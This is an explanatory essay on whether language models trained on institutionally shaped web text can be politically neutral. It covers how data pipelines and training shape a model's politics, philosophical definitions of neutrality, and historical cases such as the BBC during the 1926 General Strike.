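# Political Neutrality in Language Models Trained on Institutionally Shaped Information

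## Where a language model's political content comes from

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people. Language models are trained on trillions of words of existing writing, mostly from the web. Governments, newspapers, scientific journals, companies and social media platforms all influence what that writing contains and how much of it stays available. Can a model trained on such writing be politically neutral, and is neutrality the right goal?

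A growing minority of people ask chatbots about news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use is higher among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%), who also tend to follow the news more closely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections a few weeks before the vote.

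### Shaped text

Suppose a newspaper publishes this sentence online: "Unemployment fell to 5% in March after the government cut payroll taxes, the labour ministry said." Several people made politically relevant choices in producing it. Statisticians decided who counts as unemployed. The ministry's press office mentioned the tax cut alongside the figure. A reporter kept the word "after", which hints that the tax cut caused the fall without asserting it, and an editor chose to run the story.

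An institution, in the broad sense used here, is a lasting organisation or system of rules that can affect what people write and read. Examples include propaganda offices, statistics agencies that publish figures under fixed definitions, scientific journals that publish some findings and reject others, and encyclopedias whose editors remove claims they cannot trace to a source. Institutionally shaped information is text, true or false, whose content, quantity or availability depends on what institutions produce, reward, restrict or remove.

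Institutionally shaped text can still be true. The 5% unemployment figure is about as heavily shaped as text can be, yet it is probably more reliable than anything an unaided observer could offer. True statements can also mislead, as when a propaganda office selects which ones to print. The definition covers nearly everything in a model's training data, including a personal blog, because its hosting company could take it offline. Readers therefore learn very little from knowing that a text is shaped unless they also know which institution shaped it and what that institution rewards.

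### From the website to the corpus

A corpus is the collection of documents on which a developer trains a model. The newspaper's sentence reaches the corpus through a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages. Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2007. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the crawler stays out of paywalled pages and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that should keep away.

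Publishers first choose whether to let crawlers collect their pages. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's technical standards body, checked 504 publishers and found that 41.3% block Common Crawl's crawler and 38.1% block the one OpenAI uses to gather training data. About half block no AI crawler. Publishers usually block crawlers over money and copyright, but they can still tilt the corpus politically, without meaning to, if papers of one leaning block more often than papers of another. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) lists CNN, NBC and USA Today among 20 publishers that have opted out of Common Crawl, and Press Gazette's opt-out register includes the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times. Skrenta explains that Common Crawl cannot edit archive files after publication, so when a publisher opts out,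 it drops that publisher's pages from later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools.

Next the developer throws away most of the crawl. The fullest public account of this step comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that releases its training data along with its models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and pornography sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number.

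The language rule discards most of what the world's governments and oppositions say to their own citizens, which has obvious political consequences. Removing duplicates has a subtler effect. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact copies, then looked for near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. If two hundred newspapers ran a ministry's story word for word from a news agency, the corpus may end up with one copy. This removes much of the advantage of repeating a claim verbatim, but if a press office gets its claim into print in two hundred different wordings, all two hundred stay in the corpus.

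Developers also grade the remaining documents for "quality", which requires someone to decide what makes a document good. The Olmo 3 team trained a classifier (a small program that sorts documents) to score pages resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations higher than a sample of ordinary web text. At the AI company Reflection, staff wrote instructions for judging a page and had a strong language model apply them to several hundred thousand documents (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They then trained a classifier to reproduce those judgements at scale. Together with the removal of duplicates and some simpler rules, this cut Reflection's English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6.7 trillion.

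Reflection tested two widely used public quality classifiers on a small set of documents that its staff had labelled good or bad by hand. The classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the labels. Reflection had chosen difficult documents, so these scores exaggerate the disagreement on ordinary pages. Still, teams that all say they are selecting for quality are not selecting for the same thing. A rule against heated language, for example, would remove more text from some political movements than from others, even if its author cared only about readability.

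Finally, the developer decides how often the model will see each kind of document. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and trained many tiny trial models on different blends to find which blend gave the best results on a set of tests. The best blend was weighted heavily towards science and software. A team that tunes the blend for mathematics and code therefore also sets the share of political writing. Within each topic, the team repeated the better-graded pages. Their example schedule drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. The sentence about unemployment could go into training seven times, once or not at all, depending on the grade of the page it appears on.

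### What prediction teaches

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This process is repeated trillions of times across the whole corpus.

A small calculation shows what the procedure favours. Imagine that the corpus contains many sentences beginning "Unemployment fell because of the", and that a fraction *q* of them continue with "tax" while the rest continue with "season". The model gives "tax" the probability *p* and "season" the probability 1 − *p*. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so the average penalty is

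L(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

Setting the derivative, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), to zero gives *p* = *q*. If 80% of the sentences credit the tax cut, the model minimizes its loss by crediting the tax cut with probability 0.8. This holds whether the tax cut was the entire cause or had no effect, because the formula has no term for whether a sentence is true.

Truth indirectly influences what a language model learns, because on most subjects people write more true things than false ones. Nobody gains much, for example, by flooding the web with the wrong capital for Australia. The link between how often a claim is written and whether it is true is weakest where people disagree, or where one institution can control how much gets written on each side, as is the case in much of politics.

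The fraction *q* describes the corpus after filtering and repetition, not the web or public opinion, and people who seldom write are barely represented in it. The probabilities also depend on the preceding text. The model will assign a high probability to one explanation after the opening of a ministry press release and to another after the opening of an opposition newsletter. In this respect, a model fresh from pretraining is more like a very detailed record of who tends to write what than like a person with opinions, and it will continue in whichever voice the user starts.

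### Examples, ratings and standing instructions

Post-training, which follows pretraining, uses examples, ratings and written principles to shape how a chatbot answers people. Developers commonly begin with sample conversations. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that this step uses the same next-word objective as pretraining, so the model imitates whoever wrote the samples. Developers then train the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the better kind more likely relative to the worse. In a third step, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training reinforces those that scored well.

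The model is now trained to produce what particular people or programs approve of, rather than what people often write. Truth affects the ratings to the extent that graders can recognise it. A program can check a sum but not whether the payroll tax cut lowered unemployment, so the grader's own judgement or the developer's guidelines decide which answer to that question is rated higher. Graders may well prefer "the ministry credits the tax cut, though some economists point to seasonal hiring" to a flat assertion. Enough such ratings will teach the model to attribute contested claims, even if the corpus mostly states them as fact.

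Researchers have only partly established how far post-training changes a model's politics. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction before and after post-training, which suggests that the lean did not begin there, though Olmo 3 was the only model family for which they had data from every stage. Developers can clearly change a model's politics on purpose. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Arya, which the conservative social network Gab built to counter what it regards as liberal bias elsewhere, gave conservative answers to almost every question. When the researchers repeated the questions, Arya's answers changed on 42.5% of them.

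The developer can also influence the model more quickly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. The developer might use it to have the model present several sides of a dispute or decline to name a preferred party. The prompt becomes part of the text from which the model predicts and leaves the trained model unchanged, so the developer can rewrite it in minutes. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings considers further training the most probable cause of Grok's political shifts. An overnight edit to the system prompt would fit the timing of this change at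 least as well, and a user could not tell from the answers alone which had happened.

### Looking things up

A training corpus contains nothing about events after it was collected, so many chatbots add retrieval. When a user asks a question, the software looks up documents and gives them to the model as material for its answer. The newspaper's sentence can therefore also reach the reader through retrieval, which gives the model the full sentence with the paper's name and the date, whereas pretraining on it only changed some of the model's parameters very slightly.

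Publishers also decide whether to let AI search crawlers in, and they often choose differently than they do for training crawlers. IPTC found that 20.0% of publishers block OpenAI's search crawler, about half the share that block its training crawler. A publisher's articles can therefore be missing from a model's training data but still be cited in its answers. Platforms also decide when to show AI answers. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead.

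An operator can also narrow the list of sources. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited the same few conservative outlets for every question Brookings asked it. Its quiz answers still came out left of centre, though the cited articles were often barely relevant to the quiz questions. The choice of outlets should matter more for a question about last week's unemployment figures, because the model has little other information about them.

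### Three questions in one

Before a user reads "unemployment fell after the tax cut" in a chatbot's answer, statisticians, a press office, editors, a crawler's operators, data engineers, raters and a search system have all affected the sentence's wording or its odds of appearing. Asking whether the answer can still be neutral raises three questions: what neutrality is, whether the data allow it, and whether developers should aim for it rather than for accuracy or something else.

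Writers on the subject tend to mix claims about training data with claims about what neutrality means and whether it is desirable. Brookings, discussing a US executive order that asks for "ideological neutrality" in the models the government buys, calls true neutrality unattainable. One of its reasons is that training data carry biases. Another is that even moderate positions are political, which concerns the meaning of neutrality and would hold even if the data were perfect. Ceron and colleagues also call real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights, as with defenses of Nazism. This is a reason not to want neutrality in the sense of equal room for every view, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't achieve it, and it doesn't apply to other definitions. Neutrality has to be defined before asking whether a model can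 achieve it, because a training corpus may rule out one kind and allow another.

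## What it could mean for a model to be neutral

Philosophers have defined neutrality carefully, but almost always for governments. They ask how a state should act when its citizens disagree about what makes a life good, as believers and atheists do, and they call each such view a "conception of the good". Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, examines the common liberal claim that the state should be neutral between these conceptions, neither rewarding nor penalising any of them. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that most political philosophers seem to know whether they favour neutrality while remaining confused about what it is.

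### Aim, effect and treatment

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality*, a different work with the same main title, starts from a scheme in which a state adopts a policy because of some intention, and the policy then has effects. Neutrality could be a property of the intention, the policy or the effects.

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) describes a state as neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine (a religious, philosophical or moral view of life) over another. This test is easy to pass. Suppose legislators make one church the official church only because they think people will respect a government more if it associates itself with the majority's religion. They have no opinion on whether the church's teachings are true. Their aim is public order, so they pass the test. Yet making a church official clearly takes sides, and Patten concludes that neutrality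 of aim permits too much.

Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost no policy satisfies it. On Rawls's definition, the state must not make people more likely to accept one conception of the good than another, unless it compensates for the difference. Patten's version compares how well each conception does with how well it would do in a baseline state of affairs, and a departure from that baseline counts as favouring someone. A conception can do better by gaining followers or by becoming easier for its existing followers to live by. Patten, following Kymlicka, argues that even basic freedoms make things harder for dull or unpopular ways of life, which would keep more of their members if people could not leave. Rawls accepted that his own theory of justice was neutral in aim but not in effect.

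The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made equal effects part of his definition of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes the definition. For Raz, people are neutral only if they could affect how the parties fare, they help or hinder each party equally, and they do so because they see that equality itself as a reason. Someone who affects the parties equally for unrelated reasons has only what Raz calls by-product neutrality.

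Raz also showed that whether a country helps or hinders one side in a war depends on the baseline. Uruguay had no dealings with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose it could have sold both of them a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Starting to sell would have helped the country that lacked it, compared with what Uruguay was already doing, but not selling hindered that country compared with what Uruguay could have done.

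Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, concerns the policy itself. A state is neutral in this sense if it accommodates rival conceptions equally, however well they then do. Taxing the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25% treats the two ways of life unequally, even if no legislator meant harm and nobody changes how they live. But if a council opens a field to any team sport in a town with many softball players and a few people who want to play cricket, it treats both groups alike because everyone has the same right to use the field. This is true even if softball thrives and the cricketers never find enough players for a match.

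Some will object that a council that lets cricket fail has in practice sided with softball. Patten takes the objection seriously and compares the council to a bystander who watches a strong person beat a weak one and claims to have favoured neither. He replies that people with their fair share of resources are responsible for having tastes that are hard to satisfy, but concedes that this will convince only those who already think justice is about fair shares rather than everyone succeeding equally.

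### From governments to companies

None of these definitions was written for chatbots, and Sher (2009) points out in *The principle of neutrality* that evaluating the principle requires asking which agents it constrains. Patten's reason for constraining the state is fairness. If a council builds an expensive lacrosse stadium out of general taxes and builds nothing for anyone else, it makes people who dislike lacrosse pay for other people's enjoyment and leaves them less to spend on the lives they want. He says this reason does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company, though not an individual, also cannot tax anyone, and its customers can leave.

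Rawls did not extend his rules for political argument to the press, which a company's chatbot resembles more than it resembles a court. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (reprinted in *Political Liberalism*), Rawls (1997) holds that judges, officials and candidates should defend their positions on fundamental questions with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. He exempts "media of any kind", and a footnote lists newspapers, magazines, television and radio.

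*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) states in one sentence that the abstract principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers. The definitions of neutrality carry over, since a company can have aims, influence what people believe and treat rival positions alike or differently. But showing that a company has a duty to be neutral requires a further argument, which would probably have to be based on the number of users or the lack of alternatives. If three companies answered most people's political questions and their models shared a lean, switching between them would offer little protection. The philosophers' arguments apply much more directly when a government runs a chatbot for its own citizens.

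A company may also choose neutrality for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as wanting customers from every party. Patten thinks neutrality for such reasons is coherent. In his example, the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden.

Neutrality in a chatbot also covers different disagreements from neutrality in a liberal state. Defenders of liberal neutrality ask the state to be neutral between ways of life, but not about justice. A parliament, for example, has to set a minimum wage or decide to have none. People who want a politically neutral chatbot usually want it to avoid taking a position on such questions, so in this respect they expect more neutrality from a chatbot than liberal philosophers expect from a state.

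In another respect they may expect less, because Patten's state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that deny other people the chance to live by their own values. Where it does owe neutrality, other considerations can outweigh it. A developer who drew the same boundary could give Nazism less room than other views without counting that as a lapse. Fisher and colleagues drew a similar boundary when they tested several models that are now long out of date. For questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer rather than a survey of opinions. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented a range of views 68.8% of the time. Someone who thinks human rights are themselves politically contested would rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-4o instead.

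### Whose aim, which effects, what kind of help

A chatbot may have no aims. If so, it cannot act for a reason, so it can have by-product neutrality at most, not neutrality in Raz's full sense. But its developers and users do have aims. Gab built Arya to give conservative answers, so Arya is not neutral if the developer's aim is what counts. By that standard, a developer who gathers web text without considering politics counts as neutral, even if the resulting model leans heavily to one side. A user who asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage wants a one-sided text, and the model can supply it even if no one at the company cares about wages. If a model did acquire political goals in training, they could differ from its developer's, and one would have to check both.

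Correcting a slant is harder to classify. Suppose a developer finds that its model leans left and trains the lean away. One could say that the developer is aiming for neutrality, or that it is trying to make left-wing positions less successful than they would otherwise have been. The second description treats the uncorrected model as the baseline, which there is no obvious reason to do. Outsiders often cannot settle such questions because, as Fisher and colleagues note, nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. System prompts and instructions to raters give some evidence of intent when companies publish them.

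Whether a model's effects are neutral can depend on whether one measures them on individual readers or on the public as a whole. Imagine that 600,000 of a chatbot's readers support a law and 400,000 oppose it. The chatbot gives all of them the same even-handed summary, and 2% of each camp change sides. The summary was equally persuasive in both directions, but 12,000 people left the larger camp and only 8,000 left the smaller one, so support for the law fell by 4,000. To keep overall support unchanged, the chatbot would have had to persuade a smaller share of supporters than of opponents.

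A chatbot's effect on opinion could also look quite different depending on whether we compare it with a world without chatbots, the same people using a search engine, or last year's version of the same model. Besides influencing opinions, a chatbot can help people act on views they already hold, for example by explaining how to register to vote or object to a planning decision. It could greatly help whichever movement used it more, even if it changed no one's mind.

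Neutrality of treatment is the easiest kind to test from outside. A researcher can ask for an essay in favour of a policy and an essay against it, then compare the results. To do this, the researcher needs some idea of what counts as the same treatment, and having one rule for all users is not enough. Suppose a developer tells its model to decline any request that cites scripture. The rule is the same for everyone, but almost all the arguments it excludes are religious. Patten makes a similar point about a special tax on lacrosse. The tax singles out something that only some people value, even though it does not target particular people, since anyone can avoid it by taking up another sport.

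The training corpus can also produce unequal treatment under equal rules. A model trained on hundreds of skilled defences of one position and very few of the other may use the same computing time to write an essay for each side, yet write one of them badly. This seems to be a difference in treatment, because the essay is the help the user receives. Neutrality of treatment therefore has to include the quality of the help as well as the rules for giving it. Whether the essay then persuades anyone is a matter of effect. Equal rules and equal quality can still conflict, since a rule against false statements, applied to everyone, will weaken the essay of any side that relies on them.

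Patten describes three strategies a state can use to treat groups equally, and each has a fairly close counterpart for a chatbot developer. The state can keep out of an area, as a chatbot does if it writes no campaign material for anyone. It can provide something everybody needs, as a fire brigade does when it protects a synagogue like any other building. A chatbot can likewise proofread any party's leaflet. Or the state can help each group in the way that suits that group, which for a chatbot would mean arguing each side's case as its own supporters would.

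Raz's distinction between narrow and comprehensive neutrality helps to decide which requests neutrality should cover. A country that arms neither side in a war but keeps selling food to one of them is neutral only in the narrow sense, because food is useful in the war even though people would want it anyway. A chatbot that refused to write slogans for any party but did the bookkeeping for just one of them would also be neutral only in the narrow sense.

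### One answer, one model, all models

Fisher and colleagues distinguish the neutrality of a single answer, of one system across all its answers, and of all the AI systems in use. A judgement about one level often doesn't hold at the next. If a model declines to discuss one party's candidate, that answer appears to favour nobody, but the pattern across its answers is partisan if it discusses the other party's candidate. Conversely, a model that writes a fierce speech for anyone who asks produces only one-sided texts, but may still treat every party alike.

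Counting one-sided answers shows little about whether a model favors one side overall. In tests by Fisher and colleagues, GPT-4o laid out several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about a fifth of its answers. R1's score would be the same whether those one-sided answers all took the same side or split evenly between left and right.

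Fisher and colleagues define "uniform neutrality" at the level of the whole model as M(*x*|*K*) ≈ M(*x*|*L*). Here M is the model, *x* is the request, and *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the user, such as living in a conservative or a liberal state. The model should give roughly the same answer either way. They also want the model to treat comparable subjects alike, for example by expressing similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. The formula alone does not guarantee this, because a model that praised only one of them, but did so to every user, would satisfy it.

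Fisher and colleagues contrast this with "reflective neutrality", in which the model mirrors the user's own politics. A conservative and a liberal who asked about abortion would get opposite answers. This applies the same rule to all users and gives many of them what they want. But it would do little to help either user understand the other's position, and Fisher and colleagues warn that it may reinforce users' existing biases.

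For all models together, they propose neutrality through diversity, as in a country with many partisan newspapers. Their formal condition is that the variance of the models' answers should exceed some threshold *k*. But variance measures only how spread out the answers are, not where their middle is. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), models at 2, 6 and 10 have a variance of about 10.7, while models at −1, 0 and 1 have one of about 0.7. The first three meet the condition more easily, even though they all lean right. The condition also counts a model with a thousand users as heavily as one with a billion. A better condition would weight each model by its use and require the leans to cancel out as well as be spread out.

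### What neutrality is easily confused with

Objectivity means following the evidence, even when it favors one side. If a minister says unemployment fell, the opposition says it rose, and sound figures show that it fell, the objective answer is that the minister is right. An answer that backed neither would be neutral between them, but it would leave out whether unemployment fell, which is what the reader needed to know.

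Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, but someone can be impartial without being neutral. Iwasa recounts an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children quarrel and each appeals to their father. If he stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. If he cares equally about both, he might well step in on behalf of the younger one, and he would then be impartial in his concern for them but no longer neutral in the quarrel. Raz used the case to argue that acting neutrally differs from acting fairly.

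Centrism is a political position with its own parties and opponents. If one party wants a minimum wage of $20 and another wants none, a chatbot that recommends $10 disagrees with both parties and sides with anyone campaigning for $10.

A model can also favour someone by refusing to answer. Fisher and colleagues note that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, which would help anyone who wanted to violate those rights. A neutral party also does not have to be indifferent. The Red Cross, for example, takes no side in a war but cares a great deal about what happens in it.

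Finally, a model could match public opinion. Pretraining already pushes it to match the frequencies in its corpus, and a developer could adjust how often it expresses each view to match a survey instead. If 70% of the public supported a law, the model would endorse the law in 70% of conversations and oppose it in the rest. Each answer would still take a side, and the majority view would get more than twice as many endorsements as the minority view. In a country where people hear only good things about the ruling party, such a model would mostly repeat them.

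### Two questions, three senses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. Much of the dispute is about the moral status of the fetus and a woman's authority over her own body, questions that statistics can't settle. The model can therefore present both cases as well as their best advocates would, without giving a verdict. If its developer has no political motive, this answer is neutral in aim and in treatment. It probably won't be neutral in effect, because equally persuasive cases tend to draw more people away from the larger camp, which differs by country.

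The question "Should the minimum wage be raised?" depends more on evidence, such as how many jobs would be lost. Suppose the best studies found that very few would be. A model that reported this accurately would help supporters of the rise, but it would have helped opponents in the same way if the studies had found large losses. The wording of the question also implies a baseline, because "raised" is measured against the current dollar amount. With inflation at 3%, an unchanged $10 minimum buys only what $9.71 bought a year earlier. Supporters of a rise may see that as a cut, so a model that calls it "no change" implicitly takes the other view.

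Neutrality of effect could even require unequal treatment. For example, a developer might notice that readers are drifting away from supporting a higher minimum wage, and strengthen the model's case for it until the drift stops. Rawls's definition allows for this kind of compensation. Whether it is neutral in aim is open to dispute, since the developer is deliberately helping one side to keep the two level.

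The table compares six ways of handling these questions. Unless it mentions a motive, the developer has no political one.

| Question | What the model does | Aim | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Puts both cases equally well; more readers leave the larger camp | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Abortion | Puts one case badly, because the corpus has few good statements of it | Neutral | Probably not neutral | Not neutral |
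| Abortion | Declines to answer, and also declines "Should abortion be banned?" | Neutral | Depends on the baseline | Neutral |
| Minimum wage | Reports evidence that happens to favour one side | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral in its rules |
| Minimum wage | Strengthens one case until the shifts in opinion cancel out | Disputed | Neutral | Not neutral |
| Minimum wage | Puts both cases equally well, because the developer hopes this will weaken support for a rise | Not neutral | Depends on what readers do | Neutral |

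Refusing to answer is the only way a model can be neutral in aim, treatment and effect without depending on how readers happen to respond, and even then only when compared with a world without the chatbot. Compared with a world in which the chatbot answers, refusing hurts whichever side the answer would have helped. A developer who wants the model to be useful on such questions can still make it neutral in aim and treatment, but will usually have to accept that its answers help some political positions more than others.

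## Whether anyone can be politically neutral

A developer who gives up on neutrality of effect can still try for neutrality of aim and treatment. Fisher and colleagues would reject even this, because they hold that political neutrality is impossible in theory, and they see a separate problem in training data. None of their theoretical arguments is about computers, so if those arguments are sound, no judge, mediator or newspaper editor can be neutral either.

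### The BBC in the General Strike

At the end of April 1926 British coal owners locked out their miners, demanding that they accept lower pay and longer hours. On 4 May the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, called transport workers, printers and others out on strike in support. With the printers on strike, radio became a crucial source of news. The BBC, then a private company, told listeners on the first morning, "We have no opinions of our own and will only give objective news", according to the University of Warwick's *Broadcasting the General Strike*. That day it carried government appeals for volunteers but refused to let the Labour Party's leader, Ramsay MacDonald, broadcast a statement, according to the university's *General Strike Day 1*.

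In *The Battle of the Bulletins*, the archivist Liz Wood describes the BBC's broadcasts as heavily skewed against the strike. Statements from the prime minister and home secretary led the news, no comparable union figures spoke on air, and the BBC turned down the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal for industrial peace. The Labour politician Ellen Wilkinson, who had driven more than 2,000 miles to speak at meetings, reported bitter complaints everywhere that a service paid for by every class had given only one side.

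Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had the opposite complaint. The International Churchill Society (2013) quotes him as saying that John Reith, the head of the BBC, "behaved quite impartially between the strikers and the nation" and that Reith had no right to do so.

Wilkinson complained of unequal treatment, and she seems to have been right. Churchill thought there were no two sides to be neutral between. Reith, according to *Immovable object, irresistible force*, accepted limits on impartiality because he saw no other reliable way to protect the BBC's fragile independence. So the BBC violated neutrality of treatment, though perhaps not because it wanted the strike to fail. It could have avoided this failure by letting MacDonald speak, but if Fisher and colleagues are right, nothing it did could have been fully neutral.

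### Reasons for being neutral

One argument is that neutrality undermines itself, because anyone who defends it has to take a side. Iwasa draws on a version by the legal scholar Michael Perry, which one can set out like this:

1. A person who chooses to be neutral in a dispute needs a reason.
2. The reason appeals to some value, such as tolerance or civility.
3. Some political position rejects that value or ranks it below another.
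4. Therefore the person's reason for being neutral favours some political positions over others.

Perry's examples of rivals to neutral politics are theocracy and Stalinism, and it would be strange to expect an argument against both to assume nothing. Perry's own argument concerns reasons, so its direct target is what philosophers call neutrality of justification, rather than neutrality of aim, effect or treatment.

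The word "some" matters in the third premise because, although there is probably someone who rejects any given value, that person need not be a party to the dispute. A landlord and a tenant who go to court both want a judge who hears both of them. The judge's belief in fair hearings puts her at odds with a revolutionary who would abolish the courts, but it favours neither the landlord nor the tenant, so she can still be neutral between them.

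The problem with this reply is that somebody has to decide who the rivals are. Smith (1998), in *As Square a Circle as Possible*, imagines a society much like colonial America, where nearly everyone is Protestant. A measure that benefits every Protestant denomination will look neutral to Protestants because it treats all the groups they have in mind alike, and Catholics, Jews and Muslims do not "count". Similarly, when Churchill set "the strikers" against "the nation", he left some three million people out of the nation. If those were the two parties, the BBC should not have been neutral between them.

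Smith is right that choosing which groups to list is a political choice, and that people often make it without noticing. Still, a measure can be neutral between Baptists and Presbyterians even if it is very unfair to Catholics. It becomes misleading to call the measure simply "neutral" without naming the groups.

Someone can also be committed to a procedure without being committed to an outcome. A judge, for example, decides to hear both parties before deciding who will win. This distinction works less well when one party believes there should be no hearing. If someone thinks blasphemy should never be defended, a court that lets the blasphemer's lawyer speak has already decided against them on that point.

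*Sur la neutralité libérale* (Merrill and Rousselière, 2009) describes two philosophers' attempts to answer the objection. Ian Carroll bases neutrality on prudence instead of morality, so that even a moral sceptic could accept it. A group confident of winning power would presumably find this less persuasive than one that fears losing it. Lendell Horne gives up on finding foundations that would convince people who reject the premises, and looks for a point of view that citizens can build by exchanging reasons. That seems more realistic, but it offers little to someone who won't join the exchange.

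Fisher and colleagues concede most of this towards the end of their paper, despite the word "impossible" in its title. They allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on particular values such as tolerance. The self-undermining argument then supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can be neutral between all positions, including those that reject neutrality.

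### No point in the middle

Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are positions too. Iwasa's more exact version concerns a state that must supply some amount of a good:

1. The state is neutral only if the amount it supplies is equally far from what each person wants.
2. When three or more people on one scale want different amounts, no amount is equally far from all of them.
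3. Real states have many citizens who want many different amounts.
4. Therefore the state cannot be neutral.

In Iwasa's example, A wants −4 and B wants 6. The state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. Then C arrives and wants exactly 1, so the state gives C everything C wants. The state could supply −1.5 to be equally far from A and C, but that is much further from B. When the state supplies 1, the gap between the best-served and worst-served person is 5, and no other amount makes it smaller.

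Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying something absurd, such as 1,000, which none of the three people wants. They are then 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what they want, which is nearly equal in proportion. But the gap between the best and worst served is 10, compared with 5 when the state supplies 1. So whether 1,000 is "more neutral" than 1 depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

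The result also depends on everyone's views fitting on one line. If people differ on two issues, any three people whose positions don't fall in a line have a point equally far from all of them, the centre of the circle through their positions. With a fourth person, there is usually no such point. More issues make an equidistant point easier to find, but a country has far more citizens than issues, so a point equally far from all of them is unlikely to exist.

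This argument applies to effect, one of the three senses of neutrality, because it is about how well each person does out of the result. It is a strong argument that nobody who has to pick a number can be neutral in this sense, including a parliament setting a minimum wage or a judge awarding damages. But the judge can still apply the same law to both parties, and few people would think her more neutral if she always awarded half of what the plaintiff asked for.

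An editor is freer, because a newspaper can report that the parties propose $10, $15 and $20 without proposing a figure itself. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, complains that people confuse neutrality with describing a middle ground, when it is a discipline that writers have to practise. The editor must still choose which proposals to report and at what length. Those choices can be unfair, but they are not points on the scale between $10 and $20, and the lack of a midpoint does not show that every choice is partisan.

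### Staying out of it

Perhaps the BBC should have said nothing about the strike at all. Reith had a policy to hand, a ban on broadcasts about controversial issues. Fisher and colleagues reply that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side:

1. When two parties are unequal, the stronger will win if nobody intervenes.
2. A bystander who could prevent this and stays out allows the stronger party to win.
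3. Allowing a party to win favours that party.
4. Therefore staying out is not neutral.

Helping both parties equally doesn't solve the problem because the stronger would still win, as in the example of the father and his two quarrelling children. Helping only the weaker party is not neutral.

Mediators face this problem too. *The ‘Neutral’ Mediator’s Perennial Dilemma* (2012) discusses the claim that they face a "double bind" between claiming neutrality and correcting an imbalance of power. *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?*, a Wolters Kluwer post, notes the feminist and critical argument that strict neutrality can align the mediator with the more powerful party. Gaffney's *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation* describes the opposite risk, that a mediator who supports the weaker party stops being neutral, and considers replacing "neutral" with "multipartial",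 which roughly means on everyone's side.

Suppose a divorcing couple own $400,000 between them, but only one spouse knows it. If the mediator stays silent, the other spouse may settle for $100,000. If the mediator requires both to disclose their accounts before the talks begin, the rule is neutral in treatment but not in effect, at least compared with silence, because only the spouse who didn't know gains by it. A mediator who promised neutrality of effect therefore does face the double bind, since both silence and disclosure favor one spouse, but a mediator who promised only equal rules can require disclosure without breaking that promise.

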